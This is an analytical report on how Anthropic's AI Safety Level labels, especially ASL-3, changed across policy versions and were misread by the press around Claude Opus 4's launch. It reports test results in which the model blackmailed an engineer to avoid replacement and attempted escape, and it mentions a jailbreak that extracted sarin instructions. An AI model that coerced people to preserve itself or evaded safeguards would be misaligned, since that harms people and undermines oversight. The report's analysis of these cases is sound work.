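US officials hoped that adopting the levels would make good practice easier for drivers to understand, according to In Compliance Magazine's *U.S. DOT Releases Federal Policy On Automated Vehicles*. There is little sign that it did. Drivers mostly encounter these systems under brand names, such as Tesla's Autopilot, rather than the levels that SAE and NHTSA had agreed on. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that the names manufacturers choose can mislead drivers about how much attention they need to pay.

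Many owners of partially automated cars also misunderstand what their systems do. In one online survey, 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors, Ford and Nissan vehicles with partial automation answered questions about their own systems. Lane centering stayed on while the driver steered within the lane in the Ford and Nissan systems of the time, but not in the Tesla and General Motors systems. Most owners of all four makes believed theirs stayed on. Many whose systems required hands on the wheel thought they could drive hands-free for long periods.

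Knowing the SAE number would not have helped these owners much. All of these systems are Level 2, and the number does not show the differences within that level that confused them.

People's understanding of a scale is hard to measure. In 2021 the research firm J.D. Power asked drivers which of seven definitions best matched the phrase "fully automated, self-driving vehicle", and counted answers that corresponded to SAE Levels 4 and 5 as correct. Streetsblog USA's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021), an opinion piece, called this a nonsense question because the survey graded people against SAE's definitions without using SAE's terms. The piece argued that most drivers would have had no idea what the survey was about if it had used those terms. It also said that SAE's own public chart oversimplified Level 3.

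The criticism seems fair, so the survey provides little evidence about whether drivers understand the levels. The criticism also shows how hard it is to combine SAE's two aims. The exact wording that engineers need is unreadable to most drivers, and the simplified version is slightly wrong about the level where the driver's duty is hardest to explain.

A driver who misunderstands Level 2 may take their eyes off the road, but most people who misunderstand ASL-3 can't do anything as dangerous, because they don't operate the safeguards. The SAE experience is therefore stronger evidence that the public may misunderstand AI safety labels than that such misunderstandings would endanger the public. It would be more serious if legislators or business customers misunderstood them.

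### Authors, inspectors and users

Like both older scales, the ASLs have published definitions that anyone can look up. They differ most in who writes the definitions. SAE's committees include people from the car industry, and the CDC and NIH run their own laboratories, so neither older scale is written by entirely disinterested people. But no single carmaker or laboratory can change those standards when they become inconvenient, whereas Anthropic can change the ASLs on its own.

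Some people also needed the numbers on both older scales for their work. A laboratory director has to know the level before ordering air filters, and a manufacturer had to give NHTSA an answer. Neither scale was adopted because the public liked it. Government bodies used an advisory text as a reference point for their own rules or guidance, which is easier when the text doesn't belong to one of the companies they oversee.

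### Where the biosafety analogy fails

Laboratory staff usually know which germ they are handling. Scientists have assigned most familiar germs to a risk group based on past cases, so the director can choose the containment before work begins. An AI developer has to train a model before finding out what it can do. By then its weights already need protecting, and the tests may be inconclusive, as they were for Claude Opus 4.

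Boston University's *Biosafety Levels* explains that an unfamiliar agent closely related to one that needs BSL-4 must stay at that level until there is enough data to decide. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. But a new virus's relatives are a reasonable guide to how it might behave, whereas a new model's closest relative is often a less capable predecessor, whose harmlessness is weak evidence about the new model. BSL-4 is also the top of a finished scale, while ASL-3 was one step up on a scale whose upper end Anthropic had barely described.

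The biosafety manual, first published in 1984, could also draw on a long record of accidents. In 1949 the researchers Sulkin and Pike sent questionnaires to about 5,000 laboratories and identified 1,342 infections, 39 of them fatal. By 1976 Pike had collected 3,921 cases. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so they have to choose safeguards by imagining and simulating attacks.

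The purpose of containment also differs. A BSL-4 laboratory succeeds if nothing gets out. The ASL-3 Security Standard has a similar aim, but the Deployment Standard has no real counterpart in biosafety, because it is meant to let large numbers of strangers use a model without gaining access to its dangerous capabilities.

Biosafety specialists have come to rely less on fixed levels. The World Health Organization (WHO) regards its *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* as a de facto global standard. Under this 2020 edition, laboratories choose their precautions by assessing the particular agent, procedure and setting. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* notes that material on BSL-2 and BSL-3 now comes under "heightened control measures", and material on BSL-4 under "maximum containment measures". WHO made these changes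 three years before Anthropic borrowed the numbers for its AI safety levels.

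## How has the meaning of ASL-3 changed while the name stayed the same?

AI safety levels have been much less stable than biosafety levels. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026 and used the term "ASL-3" throughout. The term first referred to measures that a more dangerous future model would need, but by 2026 it referred to protections that Anthropic already had.

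The table follows the label from the first version, by Anthropic (2023), to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version and date | What "ASL" refers to | What triggers ASL-3 | What ASL-3 requires | What happens to ASL-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 19, 2023 | Mainly a set of measures; loosely, a model that merits them | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of self-replication | Specific measures, such as keeping logs for at least 30 days | Anthropic promises to define its evaluations before first training an ASL-3 model |
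| 2.0, October 15, 2024 | Groups of safeguards | Significant help with CBRN weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds; for the security half, also automating or greatly speeding up AI research | Broader outcomes, such as making it highly unlikely that attackers consistently get dangerous help | Anthropic is still working on the thresholds |
| 2.1, March 31, 2025 | Same | Same CBRN threshold, now called CBRN-3; for the security half, also automating an entry-level AI researcher's work | Same | Anthropic adds thresholds for it, leaves its content for later and drops the 2023 promise |
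| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | Same | Same | Same, but the security half excludes more insiders | Same |
| 3.0, February 24, 2026 | Protections for existing models | Significant help with chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical backgrounds | Measures at least as robust as the existing ones | Arguments for safety replace it |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Same | Same | Same | Same |

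### From models to safeguards

Anthropic stopped calling models "ASL-3" in October 2024, explaining that it could now match safeguards to specific abilities instead of broad categories of model. For example, a model might be so good at AI research that its weights needed strong protection, but still be of little use to someone making a weapon.

With this redefinition, Anthropic corrected the label by removing one of its two meanings and keeping the one it had called primary in 2023. It listed the change first in the changelog at the end of the policy.

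The same version also changed which models needed ASL-3. In 2023, a model needed it if it showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic had set that threshold while it was still working out the threat, and had since concluded that these abilities didn't call for ASL-3. It now treated them as a "checkpoint" that would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. It also added an ASL-3 threshold for models' ability to do AI research.

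Anthropic removed cyberattacks from the standard. The 2023 trigger covered catastrophic misuse in general, and expert testers of an ASL-3 model had to examine at least CBRN weapons and cybersecurity. In the new version, CBRN weapons were the only kind of misuse with a threshold. Anthropic moved cyberattacks to a list of abilities that needed more investigation, because it was unsure where to set the threshold and thought the same abilities might help defenders. Those reasons are respectable, but the changelog, which covers only "the most notable changes", doesn't mention the move.

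### Fewer numbers, broader goals

Anthropic also rewrote what ASL-3 required. In 2023 it expected world-class experts to spend at least "many dozens of hours" red-teaming each topic. It promised to keep users' inputs and the model's outputs for at least 30 days, and to fix any newly discovered weakness promptly, for instance within half the time someone would realistically need to cause a catastrophe with it.

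From October 2024 the standard instead set broader goals. Anthropic had to keep whatever logs were necessary and fix weaknesses quickly enough that they didn't meaningfully add to an attacker's abilities. Anthropic said the change would let it adapt as it learned more about risks and safeguards. An outsider with access could check whether Anthropic keeps logs for 30 days, but would have to judge whether it keeps the necessary ones.

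The security half of ASL-3 changed in how it treats foreign governments. The 2023 policy required security good enough that states could not steal the model weights "without significant expense". In version 2.0, Anthropic excluded state programs that specifically target the company from the standard and no longer promised that theft would be expensive for them. The changelog describes this as clarifying which attackers the standard covers, but someone who had learned the 2023 definition would probably have called it a reduction.

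Alongside the new version, Anthropic published a review of the policy's first year that listed four ways it had fallen short of the old version. It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and the new version extended the interval to six months. In one domain, it hadn't designed its tests to give the required sixfold safety buffer, and the new version dropped the fixed buffer. It also replaced some of the specified autonomy tasks without updating the policy. Finally, some tests didn't use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step.

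Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk. It explained, plausibly, that frequent deadlines had left its teams less time to improve their methods, and that nobody could predict capabilities well enough to justify an exact buffer. It also disclosed the lapses itself, and responded to the missing techniques by tracking such gaps more systematically. But twice, after missing a numerical requirement, it relaxed or removed the requirement. These changes may be good engineering, but they make the label less informative to people who assume its requirements are fixed.

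### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model. The order mattered because a company that writes the next definition in advance can't adjust it to suit a model it has already built and wants to sell. Anthropic also promised that if a model in training came close to a level it hadn't yet defined, it would pause training until it had defined that level and put the containment measures in place.

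Critics have accused Anthropic of dropping this promise. It did, in two steps.

The first change came in October 2024, when Anthropic said it would test a model against "forthcoming" ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it under ASL-3 safeguards. The deadline for defining those thresholds had therefore moved from before training to before deployment. The changelog doesn't mention the move.

The second step came in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), and this time the changelog was explicit. Anthropic had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so keeping it would add unnecessary complexity. Instead, Anthropic would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached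 it.

The version that dropped the promise also partly fulfilled it by adding a threshold called CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program. In practice, this meant a model that could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state program. Anthropic expected such a model to need ASL-4 safeguards.

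When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it had published a description of at least one ability that would require ASL-4. The policy included no specific tests for that ability. Anthropic had said that ASL-4 security would protect model weights against states, but had left the rest of the standard for "a future update". The critics are right that Anthropic abandoned the commitment, but it had partly defined ASL-4.

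The charge that Anthropic did so quietly is partly fair. The changelog to version 2.1 included the decision and the reason for it. But Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" on its web page about policy updates, and mentioned the new commitment to reconsider the thresholds without mentioning the commitment it replaced.

Anthropic's reason also weakens the case for numbering the safeguards, because if thresholds don't come grouped in levels, there is no natural point at which ASL-3 ends and ASL-4 begins. The new threshold names made the system harder to follow, since only the weapons thresholds had numbers that matched the safeguards. A model that reached "AI R&D-4" needed the ASL-3 Security Standard, and one that reached "AI R&D-5" needed at least the ASL-4 Security Standard.

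### Eight days before activation

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed the ASL-3 Security Standard's footnote on theft by insiders. In versions 2.0 and 2.1, Anthropic had promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promises controls against "basic insider risk" but excludes sophisticated insiders and those compromised by a state. Anthropic classifies insiders as sophisticated if they have lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, and as basic if they have neither. Skill doesn't affect the classification, so even an unskilled employee with the right permissions counts as sophisticated.

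| Who might steal the weights | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| An employee acting alone, without access to the systems that process the weights | Within the standard | Within the standard |
| An employee acting alone, who has such access or can request it | Within the standard, subject to the word "most" | Outside the standard |
| An employee compromised by a state | Outside the standard if "highly sophisticated" | Outside the standard |

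The main text still lists "internal employees" among the attackers that the standard covers. The exception for employees who could most easily steal the weights appears only in a footnote.

Anthropic gave two reasons, one for each threshold that required ASL-3 security. For the weapons threshold, it was most concerned about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, which it thought was more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It thought the few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not change that risk much. For the AI research threshold, it was mainly concerned about a model sabotaging the company from within, which could happen without any theft.

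The argument about weapons is weaker than it looks. A single employee who posted the weights online could give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, so having few such employees reduces the chance of a leak but not the harm it would do. If theft mattered so little at this threshold, it's also hard to explain why the threshold required the ASL-3 Security Standard at all. The argument about AI research is better, because the harm Anthropic describes doesn't depend on the weights leaving the company.

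Anthropic may have lowered the standard to one it could meet, as the timing suggests, or it may equally have noticed, when it had to decide whether it met the standard, that nobody had defined "highly sophisticated". Its published explanation doesn't settle this, because it doesn't address whether the company would have met the old wording. The exclusion doesn't mean that Anthropic had no defenses against these employees. For example, it had been planning since 2024 to remove lasting, high-privilege access to the weights.

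On its updates page, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision". The text changed little, but the revision had a larger effect on the meaning of the claim Anthropic made eight days later. Someone who had read the policy in April and heard "ASL-3" in late May would have thought the standard covered most insiders, including those with access to the weights.

### Arguments in place of levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) was a complete rewrite. Its central table lists capability thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do at each one, and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to work toward the industry-wide recommendations but doesn't commit to following them on its own.

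Under the recommendations in the third column, developers make arguments instead of using levels. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing its weights will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer can choose the safeguards, as long as they support the argument.

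Anthropic's reason is that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. In its appendix on the ASLs, Anthropic adds that it had found listing specific controls for future models "overly rigid". The objection is believable for the newer risks, because nobody knows what an adequate list of controls against sabotage by a highly capable AI system would contain. It is less convincing when applied to the policy that version 3.0 replaced, because Anthropic had already exchanged many specific controls for broader goals in October 2024.

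Anthropic acknowledges that, under this approach, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Two companies could each publish what they consider a strong argument, and outsiders would have no common term for comparing the two. Anthropic thinks the best solution would be for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are good enough.

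### What remains of the label

In the appendix "Notes on ASLs", Anthropic says it still uses the levels for "present levels of risk mitigations", meaning the ones it maintains for existing models. The ASL-3 Standard of 2025 was a set of requirements that Anthropic's safeguards could fail to meet. As the word "present" indicates, "ASL-3 protections" now means whatever safeguards Anthropic has in place, which the company promises to maintain or improve.

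The promise does set a minimum. Anthropic's classifiers must be at least as robust as its "initial Constitutional Classifiers", and the company promises to keep testing for jailbreaks and to control which trusted users get exemptions. It says the details may change but the measures will stay at least as robust. This arguably protects the public better than a standard that Anthropic can rewrite shortly before applying it. On security, however, the summary of ASL-3 protections mentions only "a number of noteworthy security controls" and doesn't list the attackers they should withstand.

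The label also no longer has an upper limit. In 2025, if a model was under ASL-3, Anthropic had judged that it did not need ASL-4. Under version 3.0, Anthropic plans to apply protections "at least as strong as our ASL-3 protections", across a wider range of uses, to models that could help expert-backed teams create weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. It also plans to identify the most worrying ways such weapons might be created and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them. In 2025, it expected a similar threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards. A model that would have needed ASL-4 a year earlier could therefore now have "ASL-3 protections".

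Anthropic has moved the stronger security to the industry column, where it recommends that developers have security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for those more destructive weapons. RAND, a research institute, grades the protection of model weights by the attackers it can withstand. Replacing Anthropic's own unfinished level with one from RAND helps readers who know that scale, but Anthropic didn't promise to reach that level by itself.

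In the industry column for the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic writes that developers will probably need precautions against "opportunistic theft" of the weights. In 2025, the ASL-2 Security Standard aimed to stop most opportunistic attackers, and models at this threshold needed ASL-3. The security Anthropic now expects the rest of the industry to need therefore sounds more like its old ASL-2 than its old ASL-3. Developers still have to argue that theft won't significantly raise the risk, and Anthropic says it will keep its own ASL-3 protections, so it may not have weakened anything in practice.

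The new thresholds are narrower in one respect, since they name only chemical and biological weapons, while the old ones also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

### The end of the pause commitment

In 2023, ASL-3 came with Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The company planned to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. Anthropic called the promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its scaling policy in a statement, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, that welcomed the British government's support for such policies.

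The 2025 versions kept the commitment and added detail. If a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic didn't yet have, the company would pause training any equally capable model. If temporary measures couldn't reduce the risk enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights.

In version 3.0, Anthropic commits to delays in only two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which it defines by its threshold for automating AI research.

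- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments of this kind. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk.

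Neither commitment applies if a competitor has a highly capable model and weak safeguards. They also don't cover a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but couldn't greatly speed up AI research. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort but not necessarily a delay.

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem: if it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. In effect, it will now pause only if it is confident that the others will too. That may well be sensible, but it means that outsiders can no longer infer from "ASL-3" what Anthropic would do if it fell short of the standard.

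Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". But he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

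The earlier texts support him better for 2024 than for 2023. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its requirements substantially in "a situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting government authorities. Version 2.0 extended this to cases where any leading developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, and if it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The later footnote gave readers fair warning, much more than they would have had from the 2023 announcement alone.

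After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that the company might still pause when the policy doesn't require it, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The addition makes clear that pauses aren't limited to the listed situations, but it doesn't restore the commitment.

### Where the label appears now

Versions 3.1 to 3.4 left the appendix on ASLs essentially unchanged, and Anthropic still calls its safeguards for the lower weapons threshold "ASL-3 protections". Its Risk Reports also use the label, and Anthropic cites the first report, from February 2026, as an example of using the levels to distinguish between existing safeguards.

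Most of the 2026 revisions concern other matters. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose, at a high level, when it has removed material from the public version of a Risk Report.

One revision does affect how far ASL-3 protections extend. In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote the higher weapons threshold, at which it plans to apply these protections to more uses. Previously, a model had to be able to "significantly help" a threat actor. Now it must be able to replace the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists, of whom there might be hundreds, for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs. This seems harder to meet, since a model could help such a team significantly without replacing the expert it lacks.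 But the weapons now need only be comparable to COVID-19 in their effects, whereas before they had to be far worse. It is unclear which change matters more.

### When a new definition misleads

Anthropic could hardly have kept the 2023 text, and it said from the start that it would revise the levels as it learned more. The useful question about each revision is what someone who learned the old meaning would now get wrong.

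Someone who learned the term "ASL-3" in 2023 would have got very little wrong when Anthropic stopped applying it to models. Later changes were more misleading, and most made Anthropic look more careful than its policy required. On hearing in May 2025 that Anthropic had activated ASL-3, the same person would have wrongly assumed that the safeguards covered cyberattacks, that a state would have to spend heavily to steal the weights, and that Anthropic had worked out how to test for ASL-4. A label tends to flatter the company using it when people remember its strictest version. There are exceptions, such as the added threshold for AI research, and the safeguards themselves may have improved while the requirements loosened.

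To prevent this, Anthropic numbers and dates each version, keeps the old ones online and commits to recording the differences in a changelog. Without these records, the changes described here would be hard to trace.

The records are uneven, however. The footnote about insiders, the most contested small change, is among the best documented, with a full explanation and a marked-up copy. By late May 2026, Anthropic had posted marked-up copies for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which changed the levels most. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but the changelog entry for version 3.0 is only two sentences long, and the second refers readers to a separate post.

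A good changelog also helps only people who know to look for one. A rival's policy team or a government office can compare versions, but a member of the public who hears "ASL-3" in the news has no sign that there are several. Anthropic could follow SAE's example and put the edition in the name, as in "ASL-3 (v2.2)". That would have distinguished the ASL-3 of April 2025 from the ASL-3 of late May. It would help less with the way Anthropic has used the label since February 2026, because "ASL-3 protections" can change whenever Anthropic changes its safeguards, even if the policy stays the same.

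## What did the press and policymakers take the ASL-3 activation to mean?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, and activated the ASL-3 Standard for it the same day. The company had never moved up a level, so journalists had to explain the label to readers, most of whom hadn't seen it before. Their articles are some of the best evidence on whether outsiders can understand an AI safety level correctly.

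### What Anthropic said that day

In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic called the activation a "precautionary, provisional action". Anthropic had not determined that the model had passed the CBRN-3 threshold, which concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it couldn't clearly rule this out.

Anthropic had decided to strengthen its protections before it knew how the model would perform. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report that accompanied the launch, the company decided after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 that its next most advanced model would get the stronger protections even if nobody had yet shown they were necessary. Anthropic wanted to have them ready before it needed them and expected to need practice in running them.

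The tests then gave Anthropic another reason to activate ASL-3. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. To be cautious, Anthropic considered the scores of every version it had tested during training, including those without safety training. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, had improved more modestly and stayed under ASL-2.

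### What the accompanying report disclosed

The Deployment Standard applied to all four kinds of weapons, but its central classifiers were at first "focused exclusively on biological weapons". Anthropic was still considering whether to extend them to some of the others. It built the classifiers by describing prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses and uses in between, generating artificial examples of each, and training the classifiers to block the harmful ones.

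Before the launch, Anthropic offered outside researchers rewards for breaking the classifiers, using Claude Sonnet 3.7 in place of the new model. This and other testing found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company says it found remedies for them. It planned to respond to new jailbreaks within days to weeks, partly by generating many variations of an attack and training a classifier to block them.

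In a companion report on the deployment safeguards, Anthropic conceded that they were weaker against threats that needed only a little guidance from a model and against approaches to making weapons other than those it had focused on. It thought both were less likely than the threats it had prepared for, and it interpreted the ASL-3 Standard as not requiring strong assurance against them.

5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, just above the bottom of the 5% to 10% range the standard anticipated. Outside auditors had suggested important improvements to the company's initial design, and it still had to reduce the exceptions to its own controls and the ways around them, among other tasks. Anthropic withheld the weapons scenarios that worried it most so as not to encourage anyone to try them.

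The system card also shows how narrow the new safeguards were. Anthropic sent its models tens of thousands of plainly harmful requests, on subjects from hate speech to cyberattacks. Claude Opus 4 responded harmlessly 98.43% of the time without the ASL-3 safeguards and 98.76% of the time with them. Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2, did so 98.99% of the time. These differences are small, given margins of error of about 0.3 percentage points. But on requests related to biology, the ASL-3 safeguards blocked every harmful response, as Anthropic had intended. The "ASL-3" label therefore did not mean that the chatbot was better behaved in general.

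### Ten articles about the launch

A reading of ten selected articles is not a measurement of the coverage, but it shows how differently journalists understood the same announcement.

TIME posted its exclusive before Anthropic had announced the model, took it down, and restored it around the time of the launch, according to *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in Obsolete, an online publication that covers AI.

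*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, an exclusive by Perrigo, opened with the prospect of terrorists engineering a pandemic, but it described ASL-3 as a set of safety measures and explained several of them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, cautioned, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Perrigo added that Anthropic itself judged whether it was complying with its policy and would face no outside penalty for breaking it.

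Three shorter articles gave the label the same interpretation. NBC DFW, the website of a Texas television station, called ASL-3 a "tighter artificial intelligence control" and mentioned Anthropic's uncertainty in its opening summary. *Anthropic releases Claude 4 with new safety measures targeting CBRN misuse*, from the AI news site The Decoder, listed the main safeguards and noted that the model might not strictly need them. In *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, Crouse (2025) wrote for the trade site TechRepublic that the model "hasn't technically passed" the threshold.

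Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) treated ASL-3 as a danger rating. It reported that Anthropic considered the model so powerful that it was "classifying it as a Level 3 on the company's four-point scale", and that this meant "significantly higher risk". Axios mentioned the safeguards in one sentence, as a consequence of the rating, and left out that Anthropic was unsure whether the model needed them.

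In Fortune's *Anthropic, now worth $61 billion, unveils its most powerful AI models yet*, Goldman and Nolan (2025) first described ASL-3 as a stricter standard with more protection against theft and misuse, then, in the next paragraph, as a category of models "powerful enough to pose significant risks". They also tried to convey that Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but wrote that the company hadn't ruled out that the model "could meet the ASL-2 threshold". This makes ASL-2 sound like a test the model might pass, when Anthropic meant that ASL-2 protections might be enough. Two days later, Fortune (2025) used nearly the same passages at the end of an article about blackmail.

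The blackmail came from one of Anthropic's tests. The company had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional business, where it read emails implying that the business would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only accept its replacement or blackmail the engineer, and the model often threatened to reveal the affair.

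The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* focused on blackmail and didn't mention ASL-3. Neither did a story by the news agency AFP, published by SpaceDaily as *Anthropic's Claude AI gets smarter* (2025). AFP did mention safeguards, but described them as protection against "rogue behavior" by the model, whereas the ASL-3 deployment safeguards are meant to protect against people who misuse it.

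The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* blurred the model's behavior in tests with the ASL-3 activation. It began by saying that Anthropic was treating the model as "safety-critical" after tests had revealed escape attempts, blackmail and unprompted whistleblowing. The next paragraph introduced ASL-3 as "a classification that brings stricter safeguards". Readers who stopped there could easily have concluded that the blackmail had led to the classification, although the article correctly said that the safeguards concerned weapons.

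| Article | How it presented ASL-3 | Anthropic's uncertainty | Space for the blackmail test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo, TIME | Safeguards | Clearly reported | None |
| NBC DFW | Safeguards | Clearly reported | None |
| The Decoder, launch story | Safeguards, activated for the first time | Clearly reported | None |
| Crouse, TechRepublic | Safeguards | Clearly reported | A separate section, over a third of the text |
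| Goldman and Nolan, Fortune | Safeguards and a category of dangerous models | Garbled | None |
| Fortune, two days later | Safeguards and a category of dangerous models | Garbled | Headline and opening |
| Axios | A danger rating | Missing | Headline and, with other deception, most of the text |
| The Decoder, blackmail story | A classification that brings safeguards | Missing, though it reported one test result just below the threshold | Headline, opening and part of the text |
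| BBC | Not mentioned | Missing | Most of the text, with similar behavior |
| SpaceDaily, from AFP | Not mentioned | Missing | One sentence in a longer passage on scheming |

None of the ten treated the activation mainly as a milestone for the company. Anthropic called it "an important milestone" in its report, and Perrigo described it as the "first real test" of the company's policy, but both wrote much more about the safeguards.

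### How the choice of words affected the uncertainty

The four articles that clearly reported Anthropic's uncertainty all described ASL-3 as a set of safeguards. This may be a coincidence in so small a selection, but a plausible reason is that a company can add safeguards without knowing whether it needs them. If a journalist writes that the company has "classified" a model as Level 3, readers will naturally assume that the company has learned something about the model.

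The word "because" can have the same effect. Maginative's *Anthropic's Claude 4 Is Here* reported that Anthropic activated ASL-3 because internal testing had shown the model could "meaningfully assist" users. The tests were part of the reason, but so was the company's earlier decision to act in advance, and the tests hadn't settled whether the model was over the threshold.

Kaplan's most alarming remark to TIME was that someone could try to use the model to synthesize "something like COVID", and that Anthropic's modeling suggested this might be possible. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, also repeated this remark in its *AI Safety Newsletter #56* (2025) without mentioning his caveat that Anthropic hadn't determined whether the model needed ASL-3.

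Several journalists wrote as if the scale had a maximum, which it didn't. Axios said it had four points, and both Fortune articles called ASL-4 the highest level of protection. The mistake is understandable, since most numbered scales have a maximum, but "level 3 of 4" suggests that a model is close to the worst case.

### Blackmail and the level

Some outlets went further and presented ASL-3 as Anthropic's response to the blackmail. Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* compared the test to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer turns on its crew, and wrote that "in response" Anthropic had activated ASL-3. It then mentioned biological weapons as something the company was "also evaluating". Semafor's brief *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) implied much the same by describing the test, recalling fears that AI would manipulate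 people, and ending with Anthropic's decision to increase its safeguards. It did not mention weapons.

This gets the reason for the activation wrong. Anthropic based the decision on what the model might help people do with weapons. It reported the blackmail in a different part of the system card, and stronger biology classifiers would not stop a model from threatening an engineer.

Journalists had good reasons to write about the blackmail. It was new and easy to understand, and it raised the question of whether people can trust the model itself. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had also advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4. The BBC reported that Anthropic considered the behavior rare and not a major new risk. Crouse likewise thought malicious people were a more likely threat than a model resorting to blackmail without prompting.

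The levels could not be used to judge how seriously to take the blackmail test. The 2025 policy had thresholds for weapons and for automating AI research, but none for a model's willingness to deceive or threaten people. So the only level Anthropic assigned to the model concerned a different danger from the one that dominated much of the coverage. Someone who had heard about the blackmail and then saw "safety level 3" could reasonably have assumed the two were connected, since the name "AI Safety Level" does not indicate that the level is about weapons.

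### Anthropic's part in the confusion

Anthropic had stopped using the levels to classify models seven months before the activation, but its documents from May 2025 didn't consistently reflect the change. The system card refers to "ASL-3 risks", and the activation report refers to protecting "ASL-3 models" and to an "ASL-3 capabilities threshold". Even a journalist who read these documents closely could have concluded that ASL-3 was a category of model.

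Semafor and Xataka On also quoted older wording that described ASL-3 as for systems that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse". This is close to the trigger in the 2023 policy, but the version in force had replaced that trigger with narrower thresholds.

AI safety professionals had trouble with the term too. The Center for AI Safety called Claude Opus 4 the first of Anthropic's models "to meet its ASL-3 safety measure, which designates models that pose substantial risk". This description uses ASL-3 first as a standard for safeguards and then as a label for dangerous models. It also makes meeting a safety standard sound like a bad sign.

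The newsletter reported that a researcher had bypassed the safeguards and obtained more than 15 pages of instructions for making sarin, a nerve agent. It took this as a sign that the ASL-3 protections might be insufficient. The concern is fair, since Anthropic had said the protections covered chemical weapons. But the classifiers were at first aimed only at biological weapons, so the episode may reflect their limited scope more than their effectiveness. Anthropic explained this narrower scope in a footnote, and very few people who heard "ASL-3" would have known about it.

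The double meaning also complicated an argument about whether Anthropic had kept its word. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3", and Obsolete accused it of releasing "a model it classified as risky" without having done so. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the levels now referred to increasingly strict safety measures.

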